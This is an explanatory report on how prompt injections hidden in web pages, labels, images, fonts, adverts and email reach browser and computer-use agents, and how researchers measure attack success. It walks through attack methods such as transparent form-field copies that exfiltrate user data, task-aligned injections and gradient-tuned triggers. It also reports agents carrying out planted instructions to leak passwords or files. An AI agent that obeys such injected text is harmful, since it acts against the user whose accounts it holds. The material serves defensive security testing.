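# Hidden and visually rendered prompt injection against browser and computer-use agents: how it is tested and what the tests show

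## What browser and computer-use agents see, and how an injection reaches them

A browser agent is a program in which a large language model operates a web browser for a user. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the model decides what to click, what to type and which page to open. A computer-use agent does the same with a whole desktop, through mouse and keyboard, so it can also work in a spreadsheet or a mail program. Several companies have sold AI browsers, meaning browsers or browser extensions with an agent built in. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), written by the founder of a company that runs its own browser agent, reports that Perplexity announced Comet in July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas that October, and Anthropic offers Claude for Chrome as an extension. OpenAI has since retired Atlas, according to its help page *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*.

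Browser and computer-use agents often read pages that strangers wrote. Anyone who can get text onto such a page, for example in a product review or an advert, can include an instruction, and the agent may carry it out using the user's accounts. Security researchers test for this by planting instructions and counting how often the agent follows them. How useful that count is depends on how much it changes with the form in which the agent receives the page and with how much of the page the tester lets the attacker control.

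### The agent loop

The model never touches the browser directly. In the arrangement that Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documents for the Claude models, a separate program sits between the two. Take a user who wants a blue kettle in her shopping basket:

1. The program sends the model her request, together with an observation of the current page, for instance a screenshot.
2. The model replies with an action, such as a left click at a certain point.
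3. The program performs the click and captures the page again.
4. The program returns the new observation, and the model picks its next action.

This cycle is the agent loop. It ends when the model returns text instead of another action request, or when the program reaches its limit on rounds (ten in Anthropic's sample code). Google's *Computer Use* has the same cycle for Gemini models, with a new screenshot each round.

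*WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for programs that detect injections, puts the loop into symbols. At step *t* the model *f* takes the developer's standing instructions *p_s*, the user's request *p_u* and the current observation *o_t*, and returns an action:

*a_t = f(p_s, p_u, o_t)*

The action changes the page, which gives the next observation, *o_(t+1)*. The developer writes *p_s* and the user writes *p_u*. The observation goes into the same model as these two prompts, and it can contain text from anyone who managed to put it on the page.

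Some frameworks also give the model a history of earlier steps. Vardanyan reports that two common connectors between models and browsers, Playwright MCP and Chrome DevTools MCP, keep every earlier page snapshot in the conversation, while his own agent keeps only the latest snapshot and a running summary. An instruction from a page the agent left ten clicks ago is therefore still in the model's input with the connectors, but with Vardanyan's agent it remains only if the model copied it into the summary.

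A model can also output several actions in one turn, such as a click, some typing and a press of Enter. Anthropic warns that such a batch can complete a multistep action before the model receives a new view of the page, so a program that requires human approval must get it before each action in the batch.

### Four views of one page

Each form in which an agent can receive a page is an observation channel. There are four main ones, and a small invented page from a shop is enough to show how they differ:

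```html
<h1>Blue kettle</h1>
<img src="banner.png" alt="">
<p>Price: 30 euros</p>
<p style="display:none">Warehouse shelf 14</p>
<button aria-label="Add blue kettle to basket">Buy</button>
```

The picture file contains the words "Free delivery this week". The browser builds a tree of elements, the DOM (Document Object Model), from the HTML and draws the page from that tree. The line about the shelf is in the DOM, but its style setting keeps it off the screen.

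| Observation channel | What the agent receives from the kettle page |
|---|---|
| Raw HTML | All five lines above, markup included |
| Extracted text | Blue kettle / Price: 30 euros / Buy |
| Accessibility tree | heading "Blue kettle"; text "Price: 30 euros"; button "Add blue kettle to basket" |
| Screenshot | A picture with the heading, the banner and its words, the price, and a button marked "Buy" |

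The accessibility tree is the simplified description of a page or program that a browser or operating system provides for screen readers, which read a screen aloud to blind users. It names the button by its aria-label, a label that the page's author writes for those users and that other visitors do not see. The shelf line is missing from the extracted text because this extractor skips text that the page's styling hides. A cruder extractor would have included it.

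Raw HTML is the most complete of the four and the least practical. Vardanyan shows a form field for a weight in kilograms that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but two lines of accessibility tree. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) left raw HTML out of its tests because HTML takes up so much of a model's input. Many agents work instead from a numbered list of the page's buttons, links and text boxes. In the sample from *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark built on Salesforce's business software, each line of the list gives a number, the kind of element and its label, and the model answers with the number of the element to click. A related method, set-of-marks, draws numbered boxes on the screenshot.

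Computer-use agents typically receive only screenshots. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across desktop, phone and web, uses screenshots as its main protocol because many applications expose no clean description of their controls. Browser agents usually receive more. *ANGLER* (2026), which tests web agents against an attacker that adapts, gives its agents the accessibility tree and a screenshot at every step, along with the task, the page's address and the previous action. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) supplies raw HTML, a screenshot and the accessibility tree.

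Some facts about a page never reach the model. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested browser agents that received a screenshot and a list of each element's index, role and label. Neither shows the address that a button leads to. The developer decides what the model receives. In the sample code in OpenAI's developer documentation, for example, the developer writes by hand the list of elements sent to the model for a form with one text box and one button.

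Anthropic's *Browser use tool* lets the model choose whether to request the accessibility tree, the page's visible text or a screenshot, so the input channel can also change between runs of the same task. A tester can't tell which channels a run used without logging the calls.

Inferring an agent's inputs from its behaviour is risky. In October 2025, Vardanyan watched Atlas struggle with the small cells of a calendar and judged its behaviour consistent with an agent driven by screenshots. OpenAI's *Publishers and developers FAQ*, however, states that Atlas interpreted pages through the labels and roles that support screen readers. These accounts can both be true if the agent has several input channels, but a tester who relied only on the calendar evidence would probably not have thought to plant an injection in a label.

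### Instructions planted in the page

Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an agent reads while working for a user, so that the agent acts for the attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They pointed out that once a model fetches documents, an outsider can give it instructions through those documents without any access to the system. Until then, people had mostly thought of prompt injection as something a user did by typing into a chatbot. One of the paper's cases was the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the page the user had open. Instructions on the page affected the model even when they were invisible to the user.

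A sidebar that summarises a page can mislead its reader, but an agent can also send messages, buy things and delete data. How much damage it can do depends on where it runs. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) distinguish agents that run as an extension in the user's own browser, with her logged-in sessions, from agents that open a fresh browser on her machine or run on a remote machine. The attacker they consider only needs to be able to post content on a site that the agent may visit.

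A model can follow instructions planted in a product review, even though developers try to prevent it. Markers in the model's input separate the user's words from the output of tools, such as a fetched web page, and training teaches the model to follow the user's instructions and treat tool output as information. But everything arrives as one stream of text, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the model infers who is speaking largely from how the text sounds.

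Their evidence comes from classifiers trained on the internal activations of four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They wrapped identical training passages in each kind of marker, so that a classifier could learn only the marker's effect on the activations. Then they put users' messages from 200 real conversations inside the marker for tool output. The classifiers still gave a probability of 76 to 88 per cent that the text came from the user, and at most 20 per cent that it came from a tool, which suggests that the marker alone does not determine which source the model attributes text to.

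Ye and colleagues then linked this measure to an agent's behaviour. They framed one fixed command, to send off a private file, in 212 different ways and hid it in web pages that the agent had to summarise. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2 per cent of the time when the classifier rated the command least like a user's words, and 70 per cent of the time when it rated the command most like them.

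This is good evidence that framing matters a great deal, but somewhat weaker evidence about the models in current products, which may be much larger. The experiments used only text, so they don't show whether a model would confuse words in a screenshot with its user's words in the same way. Ye and colleagues think that models which resist injections mostly do so by recognising familiar attacks. If they are right, a low attack success rate on a fixed set of well-known phrasings mainly shows that the model recognises those phrasings, and a new one could succeed. Anthropic has trained Claude to resist injections and scans browser output for them, but still warns developers that Claude sometimes follows instructions in page content that conflict with the developers' own.

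### Where the agent's page and the person's page differ

Two mismatches between what an agent receives and what a person sees underlie this subject. The first is that the agent may read text that no person sees, as in the Bing Chat case and the button's label on the kettle page. In a milder form, the text is out of view but a person could scroll to it, which is not possible with an aria-label. Anthropic's page-reading tool has a setting that returns elements outside the visible part of the page, and *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of how websites can identify agents, notes that an agent working from text may consider a button further down the page before a screenshot agent has scrolled to it.

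Conversely, the screen may show things that the page's text does not contain. The words in the kettle page's banner, for example, exist only as pixels. Anthropic says that content such as canvas graphics, embedded video and remote-desktop windows often has no useful entry in the accessibility tree, and Vardanyan says that Google Sheets, Figma and Canva draw most of their interface with canvas graphics. Shapira and colleagues observe that an agent that reads only the DOM may miss the content of images and adverts.

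An instruction inside a picture can reach an agent that works from screenshots but miss one that works from text, and the reverse is true of an instruction in a label. If no injection succeeds in a test, the agent may have read the instruction and ignored it, or it may never have received it. Giving an agent more input channels fills some gaps in what it knows about the page, but Shapira and colleagues add that it also gives the attacker more ways in.

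### Counting what the agent does

Suppose a tester asks an agent 100 times to put a blue kettle in the shopping basket. Each time, the page also contains an instruction meant to make the agent send the user's home address to a stranger. In 30 runs the agent starts to follow that instruction, for example by opening a contact form, and in 12 of those it sends the address. The agent puts the kettle in the basket in 80 of the 100 runs.

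- The **attempt rate** is the share of runs in which the agent starts to pursue the attacker's goal, whether or not it finishes: 30 per cent.
- The **attack success rate** is the share in which it completes that goal: 12 per cent.
- **Benign utility** is the share of ordinary tasks that it completes: 80 per cent.

The three numbers need not add up to a fixed total, because an agent can send the address and then buy the kettle. Another 100 runs on clean pages would show whether the injection or the agent's ordinary mistakes caused the 20 runs in which it didn't buy the kettle.

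In the 18 runs where the agent attempted the attack but did not complete it, it began following the injected instruction and then got lost, met an error or turned back. A more capable agent might have finished. Published figures do not always separate attempts from successes. Zhang and colleagues, who score an attack in stages, point out that some studies count a first click on the planted content as success, while others require the attacker's goal to be achieved. In the invented runs, that choice alone could raise the reported success rate from 12 to 30 per cent.

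Benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes, matters for a similar reason. In one TRAP benchmark comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash worked on a calendar site from the accessibility tree alone. The attack succeeded in 9 of 104 runs (8.7 per cent), and benign utility was 12.5 per cent. An agent that finishes only one ordinary task in eight may well fail at an attacker's task out of incompetence, so the low attack rate is weak evidence of resistance. Adding a screenshot raised attack success to 10.5 per cent and lowered benign utility to 8.6 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. With about a hundred runs per condition, the comparison could have detected only a large effect.

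A tester therefore begins by logging exactly what the program passes to the model at each step. The tester then identifies the places on the page or screen where an outsider could write, which exclude the shop's own heading because changing it would require a break-in. It is worth building the test site and planting the injection only after these two steps. Before the first run, the tester decides what will count as an attempt and what as a success. The tester also has to judge whether a person watching the screen would have noticed the attack. Comparisons between agents and trials of defences come next because they reuse the same site and scoring. Finally, the tester compares the results with exploits that security researchers have found in AI browsers on sale, where the attacker was not limited to the tester's design.

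## Listing which hidden and visible text the agent actually receives

Before planting an injection, a tester has to find out which parts of a page reach the model. Web standards determine what a browser draws on the screen and what it puts in the accessibility tree, but the agent's software then filters the page again, by rules that differ between products. A tester therefore has to check any prediction based on the standards against the model's logged input.

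### What drops out on the way to the screen

A browser turns HTML into a picture in stages, and text can disappear at each of them.

1. **Parsing.** When the browser builds the DOM, it keeps comments, the notes that developers leave in the code, but they never become part of the page.
2. **Styling.** The browser applies the CSS, the rules that set a page's appearance. An element with the style `display:none` gets no space and takes no part in the later stages. An element with `visibility:hidden` keeps its space but stays blank.
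3. **Layout.** The browser works out where everything goes. The CSS can put a paragraph thousands of pixels to the left of the window, where nobody can scroll to it.
4. **Painting.** The browser draws the letters in the font, size, colour and opacity that the CSS sets. White text on a white background leaves no trace, and neither does text with zero opacity.
5. **Capture.** A screenshot usually covers only the part of the page that is in the window.

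The browser builds the accessibility tree from the DOM and the styles, not from the painted page. The tree therefore omits text removed at the styling stage but includes all text that disappears only at painting.

WAI-ARIA 1.2, the standard for accessibility labels, excludes elements that a page marks as not displayed from the accessibility tree, according to the rule quoted in a GitHub discussion. The rule's examples are `display:none`, `visibility:hidden` and HTML's `hidden` attribute, and they do not include opacity, size, colour or position. W3C's *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree* shows that a heading placed out of sight, far above the top of the page, is still in the tree.

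Web developers deliberately place text off-screen when it is meant only for screen readers. web.dev's *Hiding and updating content* gives a style that moves the text 10,000 pixels to the left and shrinks its box to one pixel. A tool that deleted all off-screen text to stop injections would also delete this help for screen-reader users.

The attribute `aria-hidden` does the opposite. According to MDN's *ARIA* reference, it removes an element from the accessibility tree but leaves it on the screen.

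Text hidden with `display:none` can still enter the accessibility tree. One element can take its name from another through the `aria-labelledby` attribute, and the browser then uses the other element's text even if the page hides it. HTML5 Accessibility's *Hiding Content Has No Effect on Accessible Name or Description Calculation* (2026) warns developers that this is by design. A tester therefore can't rule out `display:none` text as a carrier for an agent that reads the tree.

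Ordinary pages contain such mismatches without any attacker. Vardanyan reproduces a form field that asks for a weight. On the screen, an asterisk marks the question as compulsory, while the field's name in the accessibility tree includes the asterisk's aria-label, "Required question". The form's prompt "Your answer" has `aria-hidden` and is missing from the tree snapshot.

### Which carrier reaches which channel

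A carrier is whatever holds the injected instruction. The table gives the expected result for each carrier when the agent's software adds no filter of its own. "Extracted text" here means the text a browser returns for the whole page through its `innerText` property, a common way to get a page's displayed text.

| Carrier | Raw HTML | Extracted text | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
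| `display:none` | Yes | No | No, unless a label refers to it | No |
| `visibility:hidden` | Yes | No | No, unless a label refers to it | No |
| Zero opacity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Off-screen position | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tiny type | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not legibly |
| Text in the background colour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| HTML comment | Yes | No | No | No |
| aria-label | Yes | No | Yes | No |
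| Alt text of an image | Yes | No | Yes | Only if the image fails to load |
| Text inside an image | No | No | No | Yes |
| Text below the visible part | Yes | Yes | Yes | After scrolling |
| Visible text with `aria-hidden` | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The extracted-text column is the least dependable because programs extract text in different ways. Igalia's *Accessible name computation in Chromium chapter III* (2023), a developer's account of work on Chrome's underlying code, notes that under the HTML standard, a script that requests the `innerText` of an element the browser is not rendering gets all the text inside it. A script that reads the page paragraph by paragraph will therefore pick up a `display:none` paragraph that a script requesting the whole page's text at once will miss. Many programs also convert pages to Markdown, a light text format, and the conversion often keeps alt text.

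"Raw HTML" can also mean either the downloaded file, which lacks any text the page's scripts would add, or the DOM read from a live browser after those scripts have run.

Agent frameworks filter the page further. Browser Use, an open-source framework, uses its own code to decide which elements go into the numbered list that the model receives. Such a list can leave out transparent text that the accessibility tree contains, or include a control that no person could see or click. Vardanyan writes that if an accessibility snapshot doesn't record which element lies on top, the agent may click a button that a dialog box covers.

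The channel also affects how a model interprets an instruction. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) tested injections on 13 models in 5,200 trials. Each trial presented a page in one of four forms. Smaller models complied in up to 8 per cent of trials when they received plain text. When the page kept its structure, compliance fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent. Raw HTML lets in more carriers than any other channel, but its tags may help a model tell that a sentence came from a comment or a metadata field. About 70 per cent of the injections the study found on the web were in those two places. The task was to summarise a page, so these rates may not hold for agents that click and type.

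### Hidden text in an early study of ChatGPT

In *WIPI*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested several ways of hiding text in web pages. They targeted live ChatGPT products, namely ChatGPT with seven plugins that fetched web pages and eight customised versions with web access, as well as three open models. They copied four real pages, including a news page and a forum, and planted one of ten instructions in each copy. Some instructions were harmless, such as acting as a translator, and others were harmful, such as summarising the user's earlier conversation. They tried each combination five times and counted an attempt as successful if the assistant carried out the instruction.

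With the instruction in type too small to see, the attack succeeded in 93.86 per cent of attempts on the plugins and 90.94 per cent on the customised versions. Wu and colleagues then compared four ways of hiding the text on one plugin, Web Pilot:

- tiny type: 93 per cent
- text in the background colour: 96 per cent
- zero opacity: 97 per cent
- off-screen position: 94.5 per cent

These rates are close together, as the table suggests, because all four methods hide text at layout or painting and the plugins worked from the page's source. The study did not include `display:none` or comments, where differences between text extractors would have shown up. The wording of the instruction made a much bigger difference than how the text was hidden. On Web Pilot, a bare instruction succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts, and the same instruction inside a persuasive template succeeded in 97 per cent.

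Wu and colleagues also checked whether the planted text reached the model. They put five different texts at the top, middle or end of a long page and asked ChatGPT about the page five times for each. ChatGPT returned text from the top in more than 80% of attempts, but never from the middle or end, because the plugin cut the page short before passing it on. A test that planted injections at the bottom of that page would have recorded the model as resisting all of them, although it never received any.

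The products in this study are long out of date, and its assistants mostly wrote replies, whereas current agents click and type. Its success rates are therefore weak evidence about agents in 2026, but its method of checking which text reached the assistant is still worth copying.

### Transparent copies of form fields

In *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024), the hidden element is a control that the agent uses. Suppose an agent filling in a delivery form has to type the recipient's name. Next to the real name field, the attacker has added a copy with zero opacity and an aria-label that describes it as the correct place for the name. If the agent picks the copy, a script sends what it types to the attacker and then removes the field. The agent continues with the order, and a person watching would see almost nothing unusual, except perhaps some extra white space.

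Liao and colleagues tested their attack on SeeAct, an agent framework that calls the model twice for every action. In the first call, the model receives the screenshot and describes what to do next. In the second, it receives the screenshot and the page's HTML, and matches that description to an element. The researchers used 177 steps that involved personal details, all taken from recorded tasks on real websites, and tested each one on a saved copy of the page. They counted an attack as successful when the agent chose the planted field and typed the right details into it.

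| Attack on SeeAct with GPT-4V | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Transparent copy just above the real field | 70% |
| The same copy at the far end of the page | 4% |
| Full user request, zero opacity | 0% |
| Full user request, opacity 0.2 | up to 16% |

In the last two rows, the attacker tried to make the agent type out the user's whole request, which might include travel dates and an email address, instead of a single detail. This never worked with a fully transparent element, because the model decided what to type in the first call, when it had only the screenshot, and the instruction did not appear there. When Liao and colleagues raised the opacity to 0.2, which made the text faintly visible, the attack began to succeed. It still failed completely with two open models, which they attributed to those models being worse at reading text in images and following instructions.

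SeeAct reads HTML, but that description alone would have misled a tester here because it doesn't specify which call receives which channel. A log of only one call per action would not have shown this either.

The 70 per cent figure applies to a single step, with all earlier steps already completed. It also requires an attacker who can change the site's code, such as a dishonest developer or someone who has tampered with a software library the site uses; somebody posting a product review could not add a form field. Within those limits, the result is strong evidence that an invisible element can get into an agent's list of choices. With GPT-4V, instructions in an aria-label did about as well as instructions in ordinary text (44 and 45 per cent on average across positions), so both kinds of text reached the second call.

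### Strings tuned to an agent that reads the accessibility tree

An attacker who has a copy of the model can search for text that manipulates it. *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (Johnson, Pham and Le, 2025) does this for an agent built with BrowserGym, a research framework, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The agent received each page as an accessibility tree.

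They looked for one string, the trigger, that would produce a chosen action whatever the user had asked for. Let *y* be the action, such as a click on a certain advert, and *t* the trigger. For each user request *i*, let *a_i* be the part of the model's input before the trigger and *b_i* the part after it. The search tries to find

*min over t of − Σ_i log p(y | a_i ‖ t ‖ b_i)*

where *p* is the probability that the model outputs *y* and ‖ joins pieces of text. A trigger with a low total makes the action likely for every request in the sum. The search method, known as Greedy Coordinate Gradient, replaces pieces of the trigger step by step and uses the model's gradients to choose promising replacements, so it needs white-box access.

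Johnson and colleagues tuned one trigger for each of five websites on 25 user requests and tested it on 200 others. The agent produced the attacker's action in at least 83 per cent of cases on every site. Most of the failed attacks they describe occurred when a request had one obvious next action, or when the model began by explaining its reasoning. The triggers did not work on two other open models.

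In these tests, the researchers turned the page into model input, then split that input at the point where the trigger would go. The 83 per cent figure therefore applies only once the trigger has reached the model, and the tests do not show whether a real page would deliver it. The researchers suggest hiding the trigger in a web address, in transparent type or with CSS. By the rules above, transparent type would reach the accessibility tree, but text hidden with `display:none` normally would not. A web address would reach the model only if the framework passes link addresses to it.

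They also simulated a malicious browser extension that adds a trigger to login pages. On 11 pages not used in the tuning, the agent gave away both the username and password on three, and at least one of the two on six. The sample is small, and the scenario is weak because an extension that can rewrite login pages could usually read the password without an agent's help.

### When the screen shows text that the DOM does not contain

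In the attacks so far, the agent reads something that the person doesn't see. A custom font can do the reverse. A web page can supply its own font, and the font file tells the browser which shape to draw for each character. If the font draws the shape "b" for the character "x", the reader sees a "b" where the DOM contains an "x". A font that reassigns the whole alphabet can display a readable message while the DOM contains gibberish.

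LayerX, a browser-security company, built a page whose DOM contained a harmless story about a video game and a block of apparent gibberish. The page's font made the browser display the gibberish as instructions that would lead users to give an attacker access to their computers. The same font garbled the story, which was displayed one pixel high in the background colour.

In December 2025, LayerX asked eleven assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, whether the page was safe. None noticed the danger. LayerX adds that even questions written to help the assistants find the trick failed. It doesn't state in its post how many times it asked each assistant.

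Most vendors LayerX contacted rejected its report. Anthropic replied that its programme excludes social engineering, which means tricking people into doing the harm themselves. OpenAI said the report lacked the required impact, and xAI said problems with models were out of scope. Perplexity called the issue a known limitation of language models that read web content. Google first gave the report a high priority, then closed it in January 2026 because the scenario relied too heavily on social engineering. Microsoft accepted the report and, according to LayerX, fixed the problem.

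The vendors have a point about severity, since nothing happens unless the user types the commands. But the assistants told her the page was safe without having seen what she saw, which is an error regardless of a bug-reporting programme's rules.

The eleven assistants fetched and parsed HTML without drawing the page, so the result doesn't apply to agents that work from screenshots. Those agents would read the displayed instructions, as the user does, and might follow them. An attacker could also reverse the font trick by putting a readable instruction in the DOM that the font displays as nonsense. LayerX recommends that assistants extract the text from the drawn page and compare it with the text in the DOM. Testers can make the same comparison on their own test pages.

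### Checking with harmless markers

A simple check settles which carriers reach any particular agent. The tester puts a different harmless code in each carrier, runs an ordinary task, and looks for the codes in what the model received. On the kettle page, part of the marked-up version might look like this:

```html
<!-- harrow-2291 -->
<p style="display:none">tundra-5086</p>
<p style="opacity:0">pewter-7413</p>
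<button aria-label="Add blue kettle to basket walnut-3358">Buy</button>
```

The banner picture gets its own code, drawn into the image. Long pages need codes at the top, middle and end, because the agent's software may cut the page short, as Web Pilot did. None of the codes should resemble an instruction, since the test is meant to show what reaches the model, not how the model reacts.

The log has to record the complete request exactly as it is sent to the model, after all filtering, including tool results, any history from earlier steps and every image. If the agent calls the model more than once per action, the tester needs a separate record of each call. A text search then finds the codes in the written part of each request.

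Images need more care because the agent's software may shrink a screenshot before sending it. Shrinking can blur small text or bring out text that was not visible at full size, so the tester has to open the image that was sent, not the one the browser captured. A code that is present in the pixels may still be too faint for the model to read. The tester can check this by giving the model the sent image and asking it to copy out all the text.

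According to the table, an agent that reads the accessibility tree and also gets a screenshot should receive pewter-7413 and walnut-3358 in the tree and the banner's code in the screenshot. It should not receive the other two. If it does receive tundra-5086, the software is probably reading the DOM directly somewhere, and the tester has found a carrier that should not work according to the standards.

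Testers of commercial products often can't see the model's input, but they can ask the agent to repeat every code it finds on the page. An agent that repeats a random code must have received it, but it may also have received codes it doesn't mention. In the read-out test by Wu and colleagues, the agent repeated one text at the top of the page in only two of five attempts. The test site's server log can also help, because a program that never requests the page's images or fonts has probably not drawn the page.

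The check also changes how to read an attack success rate. Let *d* be the share of runs in which the injected text reaches the model, and *s* the attack success rate among those runs. An instruction that never arrives can't succeed, so the overall rate is

*attack success rate = d × s*

Suppose a test uses ten carriers equally often. Six of them reach an agent that reads the accessibility tree, and one reaches an agent that works from screenshots. Both agents carry out 10 per cent of the injections they receive. The measured attack success rate is therefore 6 per cent for the agent that reads the tree and 1 per cent for the screenshot agent, although the two models resist equally well. The screenshot agent is better protected against these ten carriers, but it would lose that advantage if the attacker put the instruction in a picture. Reporting *d* and *s* separately would have warned the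 tester of this.

The results of a marker check apply only to the software version tested and the way it was run, because an update can change the filter and an agent that picks its own channel may pick a different one next time. The safest approach is to leave the codes in the test pages and keep logging during the attack runs, so that the logs show what the model received in every run.

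## Deciding where a real attacker could place the injection

A marker check shows which carriers reach the model, but not who could have put them on the page. The tester then chooses an attacker and identifies the placements, which are the parts of the page that attacker can write to.

### What the browser keeps apart

Browsers have long limited what one site can do to another, mainly through the same-origin policy. This policy stops a script from one origin (the protocol, host name and port in a page's address) from reading a page from another. If a user has her bank open in one tab and an online shop in the next, the shop's scripts can't read her balance.

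The policy also applies within a single page. Adverts usually sit in a frame, which is a page embedded in another, and the frame's content typically comes from the advertising company's origin. A script in such an advert can't read or alter the shop's page around it. The shop can also add HTML's `sandbox` attribute to the frame, which blocks further actions, such as running scripts or sending the whole tab to another address, unless the shop allows them.

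These rules restrict code, but an injection needs no code. The same model may read the shop, the advert and the bank's page, and the agent acts with whatever logins the user has given it. If the agent follows an instruction in a sandboxed advert, it can open the bank's page, which the advert can't do itself. Shapira and colleagues say their attacks rely on privileges that the agent already has and need no flaw in the site's code.

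A text extractor that runs as an ordinary script in the shop's page can't read an advert in a frame from another origin, but a screenshot shows the shop and the advert together.

### What each attacker can write

The owner of a malicious site controls everything on it, including the markup, the styles, the fonts and the data that the server sends ahead of the page. The owner can therefore use every carrier in the previous section's table, and can show agents a different page from the one people see. But this attacker still has to attract visitors. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes two campaigns that tried to do this by stuffing pages with search terms. One site posed as the documentation of a Python code library. It used off-screen text and a block of structured data meant for search engines to tell agents that they had to buy a three-dollar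 licence key to fix an error. The other site imitated a cryptocurrency service and told models to rank it as the official one.

An attacker who posts on someone else's site controls far less of the page. Sites sanitise what users submit by removing or disabling markup, because a comment could otherwise run a script in other readers' browsers. A strict site keeps only plain text, and a looser one also keeps bold type, lists and links. Sanitising normally removes styles, HTML comments and aria-labels, which rules out most ways of hiding text. The site's template then sets the position, size and colour of what remains. A marketplace seller has more room than a commenter, with a title, a description and photos, and can list a product that many people search for.

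Even on a site that sanitises posts, an attacker may be able to hide text using the site's own features. A forum may let users collapse or blur part of a post until a reader clicks on it, and a long review may be cut off by a "read more" button. A tester should submit posts through the site's own form to see which formatting it allows. Uploaded images can also contain text. The MIRAGE attack, for instance, works within bounded image regions of a page.

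An attacker who places an ad controls a box of fixed size on the page. *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) limits this attacker to text, images and links, with no scripts, no knowledge of the user's request and no access to the agent. But the attacker also chooses where the link leads, so an agent that clicks the ad can land on a page the attacker controls entirely.

An attacker can send an injection by email instead of waiting for the agent to visit a page. Mail programs remove scripts but often keep much of the styling, because newsletters depend on it. Newsletter designers also routinely include hidden text that appears only as a preview in the inbox. A sender can therefore often hide text that a forum would expose or delete. An agent that lists the inbox without opening the message still reads the subject line and the sender's name. Chat programs usually allow less formatting,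 but they accept files.

The last group has broken into a trusted site or persuaded the user to install a malicious browser extension. Breaking into a site gives control of all its pages, including its real forms, and an extension can change every page that its permissions cover. These attackers often don't need an agent, as with the extension that Johnson and colleagues simulated. But an agent helps them when it can reach things their script can't, such as the user's files or her email on another site.

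The pop-ups that Yanzhe Zhang and colleagues used to test computer-use agents in 2024 fit none of these descriptions. According to Wang and colleagues, Zhang's team added the pop-ups to what the agent observed, not to the page itself. An attacker who could do that on a real computer would already control part of the agent's software.

The table groups the attacks and real cases by the control an attacker needs. *RedTeamCUA*, a test framework for computer-use agents by Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025), appears in two rows.

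| Attacker | What the site and browser leave them | Attacks and cases |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a malicious site | The whole page | Both campaigns in Zscaler's report; the hidden text that Wu and colleagues put on copied pages; LayerX's font page |
| User who posts comments, reviews or listings | Text in fixed places, sometimes a picture | Shapira and colleagues; Liao and colleagues (forum comments) |
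| Advertiser | A box with text, picture and link, then a whole page after a click | Wang and colleagues; Shapira and colleagues |
| Sender of email, chat messages or shared files | Text and pictures, with some styling in email | Shapira and colleagues (email, documents); Liao and colleagues (chat, files) |
| Someone who has broken into a site | The whole page of a site the user trusts | The transparent form fields of EIA |
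| Maker of a malicious extension | Every page the extension may change | The login-page triggers of Johnson and colleagues |
| Someone who can alter the agent's observation | Anywhere on the screen | The 2024 pop-ups |

### What an attacker can do with a comment or an advert

*Mind the Web*, by Shapira and colleagues, assumes an attacker who can post comments and reviews, buy adverts, or send emails and shared documents, but can't run code in the page or see the agent's reasoning. It tests four agents: OpenAI's Operator, Browser Use, Do Browser and OpenOperator.

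The nine payloads each targeted a different kind of harm, including leaking passwords, sending out local files, posting in the user's name and switching on the camera. The camera payload works only if the agent runs inside the user's own browser and the user has already given a site such as Google Meet permission to use the camera.

The wording follows a method Shapira and colleagues call task-aligned injection. The planted text presents the attacker's step as a useful part of the agent's task, rather than telling the agent to drop the task. For instance, it may claim that the page is out of date and that a fuller version exists elsewhere. They found this especially effective when the user's request was open-ended, because the agent then plans its own steps and can easily add one more.

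The payloads succeeded in 80 to 100 per cent of attempts across several models, which is strong evidence that an attacker doesn't need control of the page's code. However, these rates are for agents left to work unsupervised, and they don't account for the chance that a moderator would delete the comment before the agent read it.

### The dispute about realistic attackers

Liao and colleagues argue that much earlier work gave the attacker unrealistic powers, because real platforms have design standards and access controls that stop outsiders from changing pages. Their examples are the 2024 pop-ups, the testing framework DoomArena, and EIA, on which Zeyi Liao was also the first author. In *RedTeamCUA*, the attacker can therefore write only in forum comments, chat messages and shared files, where sites normally accept text, and cannot add pop-ups or change the interface.

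Wang and colleagues also object to attacks that assume the attacker can edit a site's HTML. They criticize attacks that depend on knowing what the user asked for or on having the model's internal parameters, since an advertiser has neither.

The argument holds for platforms the attacker doesn't own, since a stranger can't put a pop-up in the middle of somebody else's forum. But agents also visit pages that attackers own, as the two campaigns show, and an advert on a respectable site can lead an agent to such a page. Attackers can send injections by email too, because inboxes accept mail from strangers. VPI-Bench, which tests computer-use agents with visual injections, also uses attacks that don't require breaching the platform. Giving the attacker full control of a page is therefore unrealistic only if the test assumes that somebody else owns the page.

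Where an attacker could place an injection depends on the agent's task. An agent asked to find the cheapest kettle anywhere may open an unfamiliar shop's site. An agent restricted by its developer to a company's mail and sales software will encounter injections mainly in messages and in records that customers fill in. The first agent needs to be tested on pages that an attacker fully controls, but those tests would overstate the danger for the second unless it can follow links to outside sites.

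Stricter threat models also give the attacker some advantages. In *RedTeamCUA*, the user's task always matches the subject of the planted text, and many of the tests start the agent on the page that contains it. Liao and colleagues defend the match as a way to study high-risk conditions, which is reasonable, but a real attacker would have to guess which questions will bring agents to a thread. They also write the injections directly into the test site's database, so testers who copy this method need to confirm that the site's posting form would accept the same text.

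AdInject has a similar gap because it doesn't show whether an advertising network would have approved its adverts. Wang and colleagues based the adverts on formats from Google's AdSense but delivered them from their own server. Agents clicked them more than 60 per cent of the time in most settings.

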